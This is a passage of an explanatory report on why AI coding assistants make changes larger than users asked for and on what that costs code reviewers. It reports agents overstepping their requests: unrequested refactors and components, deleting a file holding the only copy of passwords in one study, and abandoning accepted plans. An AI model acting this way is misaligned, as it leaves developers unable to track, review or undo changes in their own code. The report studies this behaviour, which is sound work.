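The evidence that tools, prompts and users enlarge a change is mixed. When researchers compared the same models in several current harnesses, the share of unneeded code hardly differed. One experiment and Anthropic's own tests suggest that unrequested work depends more on the setting. How editing tools, pricing and vague requests affect the size of a change is mostly conjecture.

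### Cursor or Claude 3.7 Sonnet?

The complaints about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 may have been partly due to Cursor, whose version 0.46 came out at about the same time. Some users switched to both together. In the forum thread *Who is the over-zealous actor*, the first poster's agent seemed to treat every request as a reason to refactor everything, and the poster couldn't tell whether the model or Cursor was the cause. Replies in that thread and in another, *Claude 3.7 is bad in cursor agent*, disagree about the cause.

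| What a user compared | What the user reported | Suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor 0.45 with Claude 3.5, then 0.46 with 3.7 | Went from excellent to a lot of unnecessary code | Either |
| OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 in Cursor's agent | o3-mini was less destructive | The model |
| Sonnet in Cursor and in three other tools | No trouble outside Cursor | Cursor |
| Cursor's agent and its simple chat | Chat almost always gave better results | Cursor's agent mode |
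| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | No difference | Not the model |
| Cursor 0.43 with Claude 3.5 | Already overzealous | Neither was new |

Each row is one person's impression, so none of them counts for much. A proper test would give the same requests to both models in both versions of Cursor and count the changed lines. Suppose the averages came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 |
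|---|---|---|
| Cursor 0.45 | 20 lines | 25 lines |
| Cursor 0.46 | 25 lines | 60 lines |

Switching to both Claude 3.7 and the new Cursor adds 40 lines. Either alone adds 5, so the other 30 appear only when the two are combined. A user who went back to Claude 3.5 would then blame the model, while one who used 3.7 in another editor would blame Cursor, and both would be partly right.

Combined effects like this are plausible because developers write a harness's instructions with particular models in mind, and other models may respond to them differently. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to such instructions than earlier models did. Forceful wording that once got a model to use its tools often enough can now make it use them too much. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes a similar problem with telling Opus 5 to double-check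 its work, which it already does unprompted. These examples come from later models and don't concern the size of edits, so they show only that the mechanism exists.

The model may also have contributed. In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said users might now have to ask for the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier Claude models. But nobody appears to have published the four-way comparison, and the dispute was never settled.

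### The same models in different harnesses

An appendix by Goel and colleagues comes closest to that comparison using current tools. They paired models' changes in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with the same models' changes in four other harnesses, using only tasks that the model had solved in both.

The averages for Claude Code and Codex were within a percentage point of Copilot's, and the other comparisons were just as close. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5's necessity precision for code was 0.903 in GitHub's Copilot coding agent and 0.910 in the command-line agent. In the agent mode of Microsoft's VS Code editor, it scored 0.911 against 0.909. Three Claude models on DeepSWE averaged 0.828 in Claude Code and 0.835 in Copilot. The paper is inconsistent about whether Codex scored slightly above or below Copilot, but the difference is within the margin of error either way.

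The largest shift for any model was 0.016, for GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code. Within Copilot's command-line agent, the 18 models ranged from 0.765 to 0.946, a gap about eleven times as large. The total size of their changes varied even more. Including tests, one model changed 0.94 times as many lines as the developers and another 5.10 times as many. The choice of model therefore affects unneeded code on benchmark tasks much more than the choice among these harnesses does.

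This doesn't show that harnesses in general have no effect on over-editing. The cross-harness figures cover only code blocks, so a harness could still encourage extra tests, documentation or padding inside a necessary block without affecting the score. The tasks also came with a written description and no user to consult. All five harnesses are recent products, three of them from GitHub and its owner Microsoft, so their instructions may be quite similar. Goel and colleagues suggest repeating the study with open-source harnesses, which would show more about how harness design affects over-editing.

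Harnesses differed much more in Qu and colleagues' tests of unrequested actions. OpenHands fell into far fewer traps than the other harnesses did with the same models, probably in large part because it asks before continuing, although its prompts and tools differ too. The traps involved risky actions more than oversized diffs. Still, a harness can apparently stop a model from doing things nobody requested, even if it has little effect on how the model writes a fix.

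### What Anthropic admits about its models

Anthropic says in its prompting guides that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. According to its guide to Opus 5, that model can expand a task by adding steps or by applying its own judgment about what the task should be. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* offers wording to prevent unrequested tidying and refactoring, and mentions that the model occasionally does other things the user didn't ask for, such as creating a backup branch.

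Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* acknowledges that when the model builds an open-ended feature, it may also fix nearby code, extend behaviour the task didn't mention, or commit more test files than the change warrants. Anthropic suggests instructing it to report such things as follow-ups instead, and to add tests only where the task or the project's habits call for them. The company says this instruction "substantially" reduces unrequested additions and committed test code, with no measurable change in task success.

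This directly supports the idea that a model's surroundings affect the size of its changes, because the model stays the same and only the instructions differ. But Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't describe the tasks. The guides also support the opposing view. They are written for developers who build their own products on the models, so Claude Code alone can't explain the habit.

### Instructions to finish the job

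A harness sends the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's message. Most users never read these instructions, which often include directions to keep working. For products that run unattended, Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 that the user isn't watching, that a question would block the work, and that it should end its turn only when the task is complete or it needs something only the user can provide. OpenAI's 2025 cheat sheet for coding with GPT-5 includes a sample instruction to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it afterwards instead of asking the human to confirm it. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.3-Codex lists the passages on autonomy and persistence among the most critical parts of the prompt.

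Anthropic says that without these instructions, Fable 5.1 sometimes announces its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for work the user has already requested. The company also says the instructions may make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. The model then has to guess more often, and a wrong guess can add code the user didn't want. This last point is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't report how the instructions affect the size of changes.

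For the page list, an instruction to finish the task should make the assistant correct the line and run the tests without stopping for permission, but it gives no reason to rewrite the rest of the function. Anthropic pairs its instruction to finish for Fable 5.1 with a second one, which tells the model to stay within the request and suggest any other cleanup at the end. Anthropic also says that developers who need a shorter prompt can use only the first instruction and keep most of the effect, but a product that does so loses most of the wording about scope.

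System prompts can also affect whether a model responds to a question with an answer or an edit. Anthropic offers developers two opposite sample prompts. One tells the model to implement changes by default and to infer the most useful action when the user's intent is unclear, while the other tells it to provide information unless the user explicitly asks for an edit. The user who asked why slide 2 was in landscape would probably have received an explanation under the second prompt, but might well have received an edit under the first.

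Other hidden instructions limit what the model writes. Claude Code's system prompt used to tell it to write no comments by default and to create no planning documents unless the user asked. Anthropic says in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it removed over 80% of the prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The new version tells the model to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has. Staff had found conflicting instructions within single requests, such as one to leave documentation "as appropriate" and another to add no comments.

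OpenAI also now recommends shorter prompts. *Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that leaner system prompts raised scores on OpenAI's internal coding evaluations by 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. Neither company has said whether diffs became smaller or larger. The token savings don't show that diffs shrank, because a model can save that many tokens just by reading fewer files and explaining less.

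### When the harness changed and the models did not

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained that its responses had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes. These changes did not affect developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API.

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used medium effort by default instead of high. Effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks.
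- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. The model carried on with less and less record of why it had chosen its edits.
- From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more.

The word limits applied to what the model told the user, but they also hurt its coding. Weeks of internal testing before the release had not revealed the problem. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation linked the limits to a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A limit of 100 words would also leave little room to explain a change to a dozen files.

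Anthropic didn't measure whether any of the three changes made diffs larger, but the case shows that a small product change can alter how a model works. Even Anthropic needed weeks to find the cause. Cursor's users couldn't see the system prompt or the test results, so they had much less chance of working out what had changed.

Anthropic links unrequested tidying in Fable 5 to higher effort, so a tool's default effort setting could plausibly affect the size of a change. In April 2026, Claude Code's default for Opus 4.7 became "xhigh", one level above high. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends keeping that setting and "seeing how far your first turn takes you". But more thinking doesn't always lead to larger edits, since turning reasoning on made Claude Sonnet 4's repairs slightly smaller in the single-function tests by Zhu and colleagues.

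### Tools that rewrite whole files

A harness may let the model replace a passage, apply a patch or write out a complete file. The model can correct the page list by supplying the old line and the new one for the harness to swap, but if it writes out the complete file, it has to reproduce every other line as well.

When a model rewrites a whole file to change one line, each line it copies is a chance for an unintended change. If it copies everything else exactly, the diff still shows one line removed and one added. But suppose it accidentally alters one line in 500 (an invented rate). Across a 300-line file, the chance of at least one stray change is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45%. If it writes only five lines, the chance is about 1%. A model that is already writing out the whole file may also make deliberate improvements to other parts of it.

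Anthropic lists rewriting whole files for small changes as a known behaviour of Fable 5.1, and advises developers to steer the model towards targeted edits. But *How Coding Agents Actually Work Under the Hood*, from the newsletter aiweekender, explains that the text to be replaced must match the file exactly, so a difference in spacing can make a targeted edit fail or change the wrong passage. A model might respond to repeated failures by rewriting the whole file, though this is a guess.

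No published study seems to have given one model the same tasks with different editing tools and compared the diffs, though this would be a useful experiment. Goel and colleagues found unneeded code in separate blocks. Whole-file rewriting can't explain most of that code unless the blocks came from rewrites, and their study doesn't break the results down by editing tool.

### Edits that nobody approves first

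When a harness asks before each edit, the user can stop an unwanted one. The Cursor user whose assistant added a server-health component while editing a button could have rejected the component before it reached the project. With automatic approval, the assistant can build on the component before the user looks at it.

The first poster in the overzealous-actor thread wondered whether to turn off "YOLO", Cursor's setting for running actions without confirmation. Automatic approval has since become common, and Claude Code now starts terminal sessions with it on. In a July 2026 talk published on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, an Anthropic employee said he no longer remembered pressing "yes" and "allow".

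Approval limits a change only if the user reads the proposals and refuses some of them, because it doesn't make the model propose less. The OpenHands result suggests that stopping to ask can prevent unrequested actions, but it doesn't show how many lines an approval step would keep out of an ordinary diff.

A "plan only" mode may still give the model tools that write files, as aiweekender points out, and the model can then edit the project when it is supposed to be planning. Removing those tools prevents this more reliably than telling the model not to edit files.

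### Paying by the request

Some people suspect that pricing makes turns larger. Suppose a plan charges $20 for 500 messages, or 4 cents each, no matter how much work a message requires. Five small fixes would cost 20 cents if requested separately but only 4 cents if requested in one message. This gives the user a reason to bundle them and to prefer an assistant that does as much as possible before it replies. If the plan charged by the token, bundling would save much less.

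Per-message pricing gives the seller the opposite incentive, because a company that receives 4 cents for a message but pays for all the computing the message uses would earn more from short turns. Such pricing would also mainly increase the work people request, rather than the amount of unneeded or unrequested code.

This explanation is conjecture, with no published measurements to support it, and it can't account for the whole problem. Developers who use Anthropic's models through its API pay by the token, yet the company still gives them prompt wording to prevent unrequested additions.

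### Requests that leave the scope open

A vague request leaves more decisions to the assistant. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) says that Claude acts on its best guess where the user's instructions don't settle something, and that a bigger job involves more of these guesses. Liu and colleagues found that first instructions often leave something out, so such guesses are common.

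Users can also enlarge a change on purpose. Anthropic suggests that people who want a full-featured dashboard ask for as many relevant features as possible and tell the model to go beyond the basics. That wording suits a demonstration, but if someone saves it as a standing instruction, it could also enlarge a one-line fix.

Advice to write shorter prompts may make scope less clear if people follow only part of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired outcome and letting the model choose how to reach it, but it also tells users to state the constraints that matter. "The page list should include the last page" describes an outcome but doesn't specify which files may change. Adding "change only this function" sets that limit, unless the repair needs an edit elsewhere.

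Even a clear limit may have less effect as a session gets longer. In one open-source agent, file contents, command output and search results typically make up 70–80% of the text the model reads, according to research summarised in the newsletter aiweekender. The newsletter suggests that recent errors and logs can then outweigh earlier rules, typically after about 30 turns with heavy tool use. This could explain why some Cursor users found that Claude 3.7 ignored their rules unless they repeated them, although none said how long their sessions were.

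## What developers lose track of, and what it costs

After an assistant edits a dozen files in one turn, a developer can lose track of where the code changed, why it changed, or how to get the earlier version back. Most research on the consequences concerns code review. In the largest study, reviews took about 50% longer after firms adopted coding agents, but pull requests were no bigger than before, so bigger changes can't explain most of the delay. At another company, pull requests did grow, and people reviewed a smaller share of them.

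### Where, why and the way back

The Cursor user who was editing a button when an unannounced server-health component appeared had lost track of where the code had changed. This is the easiest loss to repair, because a diff would have shown the new component. But when one commit covers ten turns, its diff doesn't show which request led to which edit, and it omits anything that one turn added and a later turn removed.

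The reason for a change is harder to recover. When the assistant fixes a bug in the page list and deletes a line elsewhere that compensated for it, the diff shows both edits but not the connection between them. A colleague who notices the deletion a month later might take it for a mistake and restore the line.

Sometimes even the person submitting the code can't vouch for it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, by Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), describes a contributor to Beekeeper Studio, a database tool, who withdrew a pull request over concerns about validating Claude's output. Asking the assistant for its reasons doesn't always help. During the Claude Code bug of spring 2026, the model was losing the record of why it had made its edits.

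Developers can have trouble undoing a change even when they know exactly what changed. Suppose a developer commits in the morning and then asks for the page-list fix, the renamed setting and a new export button, without committing in between. That afternoon, the developer finds that the new name breaks a script on another machine. Going back to the morning's commit would undo all three changes. To undo only the rename, the developer has to find its lines in files that the other two requests may also have changed.

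If the assistant deletes a file that was never in the project's history, the file may be permanently lost, as happened to the only copy of the passwords in Qu and colleagues' tests. Such losses seem to be rare in practice, based on Tang and colleagues' data. More often, developers lose time untangling edits.

### Whether reviewers reject large changes

Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025, and compared them with 567 that the same people had made without it. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. The paper lists excessive size among the most common reasons for rejecting the Claude Code pull requests.

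That finding rests on three pull requests. Of the 92 that maintainers rejected, 59 were closed without any explanation. Among the rest, 11 were rejected in favor of a different solution, five existed only to run automated checks, three were obsolete and three were too large. One of the oversized ones, in the design program SolveSpace, was closed with a request for "smaller, more focused PRs". The study can't show how many of the 59 unexplained rejections were also about size, but some may have been, since a maintainer who doesn't want to read a huge diff may not want to explain the rejection either.

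It also found that 39.9% of the agent's pull requests served more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of those made without the agent. Mixing tasks makes it harder to tell why a particular line changed, though few reviewers would object to a bug fix that comes with a test for the same bug. The most common mixtures all included tests: a new feature with tests (9.0% of the agent's pull requests), a refactor with tests (7.7%) and a bug fix with tests (7.7%). If those groups don't overlap, they make up about three-fifths of the mixed pull requests.

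Later research on larger collections does find a link between size and rejection. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), a review of this work, reports that Ehsani and colleagues (2026) found agents' larger changes were merged less often, and that Destefanis and colleagues (2026) found the same for every agent they studied. Splitting a large change wouldn't necessarily get it merged. Ehsani and colleagues traced most rejections to abandonment by reviewers, duplicated work, and failing builds or tests. A large change is often an attempt at a harder task, and it has more places where a test can fail. To separate the effect of size from that of difficulty, researchers would need to submit the same work in one piece to some reviewers and in several pieces to others.

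Concern about large changes is much older than coding agents. In a 2013 study at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change, and that reviews also spread knowledge of the code around a team. In 2014, McIntosh and colleagues linked low review coverage to more defects after release. In 2015, Bosu and colleagues found that a smaller share of review comments was useful when a change touched more files. They also found that reviewers made more useful comments as they gained experience during their first year. All three studies covered changes written by people.

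As with the page-list fix, reviewers often need information from outside the diff. In Phoenix, an open-source project, an agent edited some documentation, and the reviewer suggested highlighting a more commonly used function, which was defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. Farrag checked 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for references of this kind and found them in 6.5%, probably an undercount because the automatic method misses many. The odds of such a reference were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. People's pull requests showed a similar pattern. Reviewing a ten-line change in a big project can therefore take more work than reviewing a longer change in a small one.

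### Slower reviews of pull requests that did not grow

The best evidence on how code review changes when a whole firm adopts agents comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Firms adopted agents at different times, so they could compare the change at each adopting firm with the change over the same months at firms that had not adopted yet. This removes trends that affected all the firms equally, but not the effects of anything else a firm changed when it adopted agents.

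There are two versions of the results, one from August and one from November. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises the August review findings. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) gives the main figures from the November version, which has newer data. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting agents.

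| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | Small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

In the August version, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, from 13% to about 25%. The number of pull requests also rose, so a firm that used to handle 100 and return 13 would now handle 123 and return about 31.

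The size of pull requests didn't change significantly. The other estimates fit this, since 30% more code spread over 23% more pull requests is about 6% more lines in each. The November figures also give about 6%. That increase can't plausibly explain on its own why reviews took roughly 50% longer, unless slightly longer code is much harder to review.

A better explanation is that agents' code needs more repair, which would account for the extra comments and returned pull requests. Chen and Stratton's model allows for this, but the data don't measure it directly, and firms may also have become stricter about approving code. One junior engineer told the researchers that the company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Only one senior colleague could approve changes on the engineer's project, and did so about once a week. A rule like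 that would lengthen reviews even if the code were as good as before.

Reviewers are also in short supply. In the November data, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once they had started. Review labour rose by 43.4%, only slightly more than the number of pull requests. If that figure reflects hours of work, reviewers spent little more time on each pull request, and most of the delay was waiting, either for the reviewer or for the author to make the requested changes. Firms can't easily fix this by assigning more people, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews.

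The study undermines the idea that reviews at these firms slowed down because each pull request had become much longer. Large changes made in a single turn could still have slowed reviews, since one turn's work may be spread over several pull requests. The averages also mix agents' pull requests with people's, so one group's could have become longer while the other's became shorter. And a diff of the same length can take more thought to review if it contains extra checks that alter what the program does.

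The slower reviews may help. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, which Woodruff takes as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra mistakes. That is plausible, but the number of bug reports is weak evidence of how serious the bugs were. Firms that pay to monitor their engineering teams may also review code more carefully than most.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

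Larger pull requests coincided with lighter human review at a software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

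| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. The preferred estimate of He and colleagues is that the tools multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. Total pull requests still tripled because more people were submitting them, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

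The falling percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. At the start, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The author may be the only person who read each of those unreviewed changes, and if the author left the details to an agent, perhaps nobody read them.

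Yet the share of merged changes that the company later undid stayed flat, and so did the number of follow-up fixes. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that developers still understood the code. A team reverts a change only when someone notices a fault, and an unnecessary check or an odd design can stay in a program for years without causing one.

Review time did not rise in step with pull request size at this company either. When its developers started using AI, their average pull request grew by about 37%, but average review time rose by only about 12%. At Chen and Stratton's firms, size stayed flat and review time rose by half. The two studies measure review time differently, and this company had handed much of the review work to bots. Even so, the way a firm organises its reviews seems to affect the delay more than the average diff's length.

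Agents may not be the main reason that human review got lighter. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 open-source projects before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did the reviews of 228 developers in projects without agents. Awan concludes that the trend is wider than agent use. However, some developers in the comparison group may have used agents that left no trace, which would hide part of the effect.

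### Fast merges and slow reviews

In contrast to the delays inside firms, agents' pull requests in public projects often merge faster than people's, partly because many get no review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. These projects merged 69% of agents' test pull requests, 41% of their refactors and 25% of their bug fixes without review, while the figures for people ranged from 8% to 14%. The gap has been narrowing.

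The paper suggests that projects skip review where the risk seems low. That makes sense for a new test, but it is less reassuring for a refactor, which is supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, because developers can't know whether it did without checking.

When people do discuss agents' work, they often discuss it more than they do other people's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that pull requests from four of the five agents they studied drew more comments on average than people's did, and Devin's drew the most. Codex's drew fewer comments than the other agents' and merged faster.

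*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that Faros AI, a developer analytics vendor, compared the periods of lowest and highest AI use at each of its customers' organisations, covering 22,000 developers. In the period of highest use, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. This comparison is much weaker than Chen and Stratton's, because anything else that changed between the two periods could also have affected the results. Faros AI also has an interest in finding such problems, because it sells tools for measuring them.

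### What reviewers blame

Developers name the size of AI-assisted pull requests as one of several problems. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads and surveyed 2,590 more. The developers also blamed the volume and quality of these pull requests, pressure to be productive, and authors who took too little responsibility for what they submitted.

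Developers who lose track of their own changes can make extra work for reviewers. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) quotes an interviewee who said of colleagues using AI that "they don't look at the code they're producing". A reviewer who wonders why a line is there can normally ask its author. If the author never read the line, the reviewer has to work out the reason alone or ask an agent that may no longer have the original session. Some of the added comments in Chen and Stratton's data could be questions of this kind, though nobody has checked.

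About 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it made them faster. But those who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't. The most likely reason, which Newman and colleagues also suggest, is that people with the longest queues are the most eager for help.

These are opinions from one large software company, and only 9% of the developers surveyed responded. People who are fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to answer. The survey also can't show that pull requests at the company had grown. Reviewers may remember the worst diffs better than the ordinary ones, so they could report a problem with size even if the average stayed the same.

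### Whether anyone understood the change

Review times, comments and reverts are indirect signs of how well developers understand a change. A reviewer might approve a change in two minutes because it is clear or because it is too hard to follow. A long discussion might mean that the code is confusing, or that the reviewers understand it but disagree about the design.

Some other research, summarised by He and colleagues, finds that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding of the code and their sense of owning it. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls these losses cognitive debt and intent debt. The idea, as with financial debt, is that a team saves effort now but has more work later, when it has to change code that nobody can explain.

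In a controlled experiment, however, developers extended code that other people had written with AI help, and there was no sign that it was harder to maintain. Both results can be true, because a developer may remember little about a change that an agent made, yet a newcomer may still be able to read the finished code and work with it. If so, the developer's poor recall would matter most where the code isn't clear on its own, as with the deleted line in the page-list example.

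Agents leave more written explanation than people usually do. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, the median description of a Claude Code pull request was 355 words, against 56 for the same developers' other work. Awan found that developers' descriptions became 76.8% longer after agents arrived. A long description could preserve the reasons for a change, but it also takes time to read and may still omit the edit that a reviewer would want to know about.

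A direct test would have developers ask an agent for a change, review it as they normally do, and a week later answer questions without looking at the code, such as which files changed and why the agent deleted a particular line. They would then have to remove one part of the change and keep the rest. Varying the size of the change would show whether larger changes are harder to keep track of. The test would also need a comparison group who had written the same change by hand, because people forget their own code too.

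## Limiting a change before and during a turn

Reviewing a change to a dozen files is slow, so developers also try to keep changes small. They can ask the assistant to preserve existing code, give it one step at a time, approve a plan before it edits anything, name the files it may touch, or keep standing rules in the project. Asking it to preserve existing code has the best evidence. In repairs to short functions, adding one sentence with this request cut the excess changes by a third and made the repairs slightly more likely to work. It is less clear whether this helps in a whole project. Studies of the other methods mostly measure whether the code works or whether the assistant obeyed, rather than how much it changed.

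### Asking the assistant to preserve the code

Zhu and colleagues gave each model the same broken functions with two versions of the prompt. The first ended with "Fix and complete my function," and the second differed only by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible."

With the added words, the average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131. For a model that only adds code to a 100-token function, this means going from about 26 added tokens to about 16. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points on average. The models that over-edited most also improved most. GPT-5.5 with reasoning on fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already had little excess, barely changed. Other wordings of the instruction had similar effects.

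Zhu and colleagues think the instruction makes a model treat the existing code as something to keep rather than improve. Part of the effect may come from offsetting the word "complete" in the request. But even with the instruction, GPT-5.5's excess was about twice Opus 4.7's without it.

Luo and colleagues were more pessimistic about asking for small patches in whole projects. They sorted the 28 systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by how explicitly their instructions asked for small patches. On average, systems with an explicit request changed 209% more lines than the developers did, those with no request changed 191% more, and those with only a hint changed 50% more. Luo and colleagues infer that the way a system produces its repair matters far more than the wording of its prompt.

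This doesn't show that the sentence has no effect in a large project. The systems used different models and tools, and nobody ran the same system with and without the sentence. Some builders may have added it because their patches were too big.

In a project, unlike in a single function, an assistant can follow the instruction to preserve the original code and still add three test files and a helper script. Most of the extra edits that Goel and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified were tests, so this instruction might not prevent them. Anthropic's wording for Fable 5.1 also covers additions, because it tells the model to report extra work as follow-ups.

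For a bug fix, the sentence takes seconds to type and is worth including. It is less useful for a new feature, where most of the code has to be new.

### Giving it one step at a time

Experienced developers often give an assistant only part of a job in each turn. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 of them at work and surveyed 99 more. The typical developer they observed had the agent carry out 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never had the agent run more than six at once. Another described three steps for letting users score annotations and told the agent to "do just step 1".

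Splitting a task into separate requests should help because the developer can read each diff before the next one arrives, and a wrong guess in the first step doesn't spread to the others. Each diff also corresponds to one request, so the reason for an edit is easier to find later.

The study describes what these developers do but doesn't compare the diffs from short and long requests. Eight of the 13 still said agents might do more than asked, such as creating extra files or rewriting whole sections. The survey went to people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, who may be unusually skilled at managing agents.

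Splitting a change across turns fails when its parts only work together. If the assistant renames the setting in three files per turn, the program stays broken until the third turn. The developer could have the program accept both names in the meantime, but someone has to remove that extra code later.

### Approving a plan before any edit

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project and then describes which files it intends to change and how. The user can correct the plan before the agent edits anything. For the page list, a good plan would explain why a line elsewhere also has to be removed.

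In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use plans. One recalled that working without a plan had produced "a huge changeset that I cannot review". But a plan prevents this only if someone reads it. Six of the ten skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or skipped past them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmation prompts had trained them to keep pressing Enter.

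An agent can also depart from a plan after the user accepts it. In an experiment by Felder and colleagues, 16 developers each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager. They planned one feature with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other with Waypoint, a tool the researchers built. Waypoint lets the developer comment on individual parts of the plan and lists checks that the agent must complete. Agents then carried out all 32 plans unsupervised.

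The researchers traced 51 requests that developers had added to their plans. Agents followed 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans and 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans. The requests differed between the two groups, so the gap may not be entirely due to the tool.

A change can grow even when the developer has accepted a plan to limit it. In one case, a developer wanted to avoid separate edits to 83 places in the code, so the plan introduced a shared data-access layer. The agent built the layer but used it in only one place, then edited the other places individually, across 34 files.

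Felder and colleagues don't report whether plans made the changes smaller overall, and reviewing a plan can make a change larger. Developers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times in Waypoint and six times in the ordinary plan modes. The agents then added an average of 7.6 test cases for Waypoint plans and 3.3 for ordinary plans.

Plans made no difference to the features' test results. All 32 planned versions passed, and so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. But the tests were incomplete. One version passed even though the agent had skipped the web and mobile parts of its plan.

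In a larger experiment, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by four models to measure how a plan affects an agent's success at fixing bugs. The standard plan was to find the bug, reproduce it, patch it and check the patch, but nothing enforced it. All four models solved fewer tasks without the plan. Removing one part of the plan could do more harm than removing all of it, while repeating the full plan every five steps helped. The plans set out general procedures rather than permitted edits, so the results may not apply to limits on the size of a change. But they suggest that an instruction given once can lose its effect during a long turn.

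### Why it helps to switch off the writing tools

A plan limits a change more reliably if the harness withholds the editing tools, and any shell commands that can write files, until the user approves the plan, because the model then can't start editing early.

The evidence for this is indirect. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared two similar agent loops. In one, the software capped the number of iterations and protected certain files. In the other, the rules appeared only in the prompt, and the agents often exceeded the cap, once running 67 iterations when the limit was 30. The two loops also differed in other ways, and neither tested a planning stage.

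Also, switching off the tools protects the code only until the user approves the plan. The agent then gets the tools back and can do what it did in the 34-file case.

### Naming the files that may change

Developers can also limit the editing stage by listing the files the assistant may change. One developer surveyed by Huang and colleagues supplied file names, variables and error messages to get "small and specific modifications". The Cursor user whose assistant added a server-health component could have limited the request to the button's file. Some harnesses can also block edits to files outside the list, which is safer than relying on the prompt.

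Agents seem to be worse at following rules that limit what they do than rules that add a step. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' rules about AI. The agents sometimes obeyed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that an AI had helped, but never obeyed rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it over. Even when the prompt quoted the ban, only one agent ever refused, and in at most 10% of runs. Limiting edits to two files is a much smaller restriction than abandoning the task, so agents probably comply with a file list more often.

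The main risk is that the list omits a file the repair needs. An assistant that is allowed to edit only the file with the page-list function can't remove the compensating line in another file, so it leaves the repair incomplete or writes a workaround in the permitted file. The user can reduce this risk by telling the assistant to stop and ask if another file has to change. A file list also doesn't prevent padding inside the permitted files.

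### Standing rules

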